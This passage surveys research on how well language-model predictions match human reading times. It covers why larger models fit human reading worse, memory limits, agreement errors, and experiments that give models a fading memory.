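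Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the reversal to memory. A model that has learned where Elvis Presley was born might give the last word of "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo" a probability of 90%, for a surprisal of only 0.15 bits. Many readers don't know the fact or have forgotten it, so the word slows them down. Consistent with this, Oh and Schuler compared 17 models and found that larger ones increasingly underestimated how long people spend on names. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) cites evidence that the pattern persists when researchers remove the test passages from the training text, so it need not come from models having seen those passages before. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) suggests that the reversal also arises because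 reading times follow the simple statistics of short word sequences more closely than the complex patterns that large models learn.

Slow reading is not an error, so these studies don't directly measure whether models reason badly. But Oh and Linzen also discuss a mistake people make. In a sentence such as "The keys on the table is rusty", people sometimes miss that the verb should be "are", because the nearer noun, "table", is singular. Language models make this mistake much less often. A model that can look back at every earlier word is less likely to lose track of the subject.

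Larger models may still contain more human-like expectations than their final predictions suggest. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and most studies use the predictions from the last one. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) also calculated predictions from the inner layers. In larger models, these inner-layer predictions matched human reading at least as well as the predictions of smaller models did. This matters for psychologists who want to use large models to study reading, but less for users, who see only the last layer's output.

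### Giving a model a fading memory

If perfect memory makes models unlike people, weakening it should make them more alike. The results so far are inconsistent. In *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024) made a small model pay less attention to words further back. Adding this bias to an already trained model worsened its overall fit to reading times. The fit became better than an ordinary model's when they trained the model from the start with a version of the bias in which attention to earlier words declined at different rates in different parts of the model.

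A shorter memory is not always more human-like. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) varied how many earlier words GPT-2 could use, and the model's fit to reading times followed a U-shaped curve. The paper attributes this to readers having a limited memory for recent words but also keeping track of who and what a text is about.

Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, built the limit in from the start. They trained small models on about as much language as a child hears, some with perfect memory and some with a memory that faded with distance. The models with fading memory learned language slightly worse if the fading began with the most recent word, but slightly better if the last three to seven words stayed intact, as they roughly do for people. On a grammar test, the latter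 models scored about one percentage point higher than ordinary models after training on 10 million words, and 2.3 points higher after 100 million.

The same models were worse at predicting how long people take to read. Superhuman knowledge can't be the reason, because none of them was trained on more text than a child reads. They also didn't underestimate reading times for rare words, as Oh and Schuler found large models do.

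Thamma and Heilbron mention two possible reasons for the better grammar. Most grammatical links are between nearby words, so a fading memory focuses a model on the words that matter most. It may also force the model to find abstractions, because it can't rely on a memory of the exact words. They could not tell which was responsible, and they expect the benefit to shrink in models trained on far more text. But if abstraction played a part, it made these models more accurate. The gains were clearest in areas such as subject-verb agreement, where people make mistakes with phrases like "the keys on the table".

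None of these experiments gave a model anything like human motives. People often reason towards the conclusion they would like to be true, and giving a model a fading memory would not produce that habit. Copying human motivation might produce it, even in a model that was never trained on human writing.
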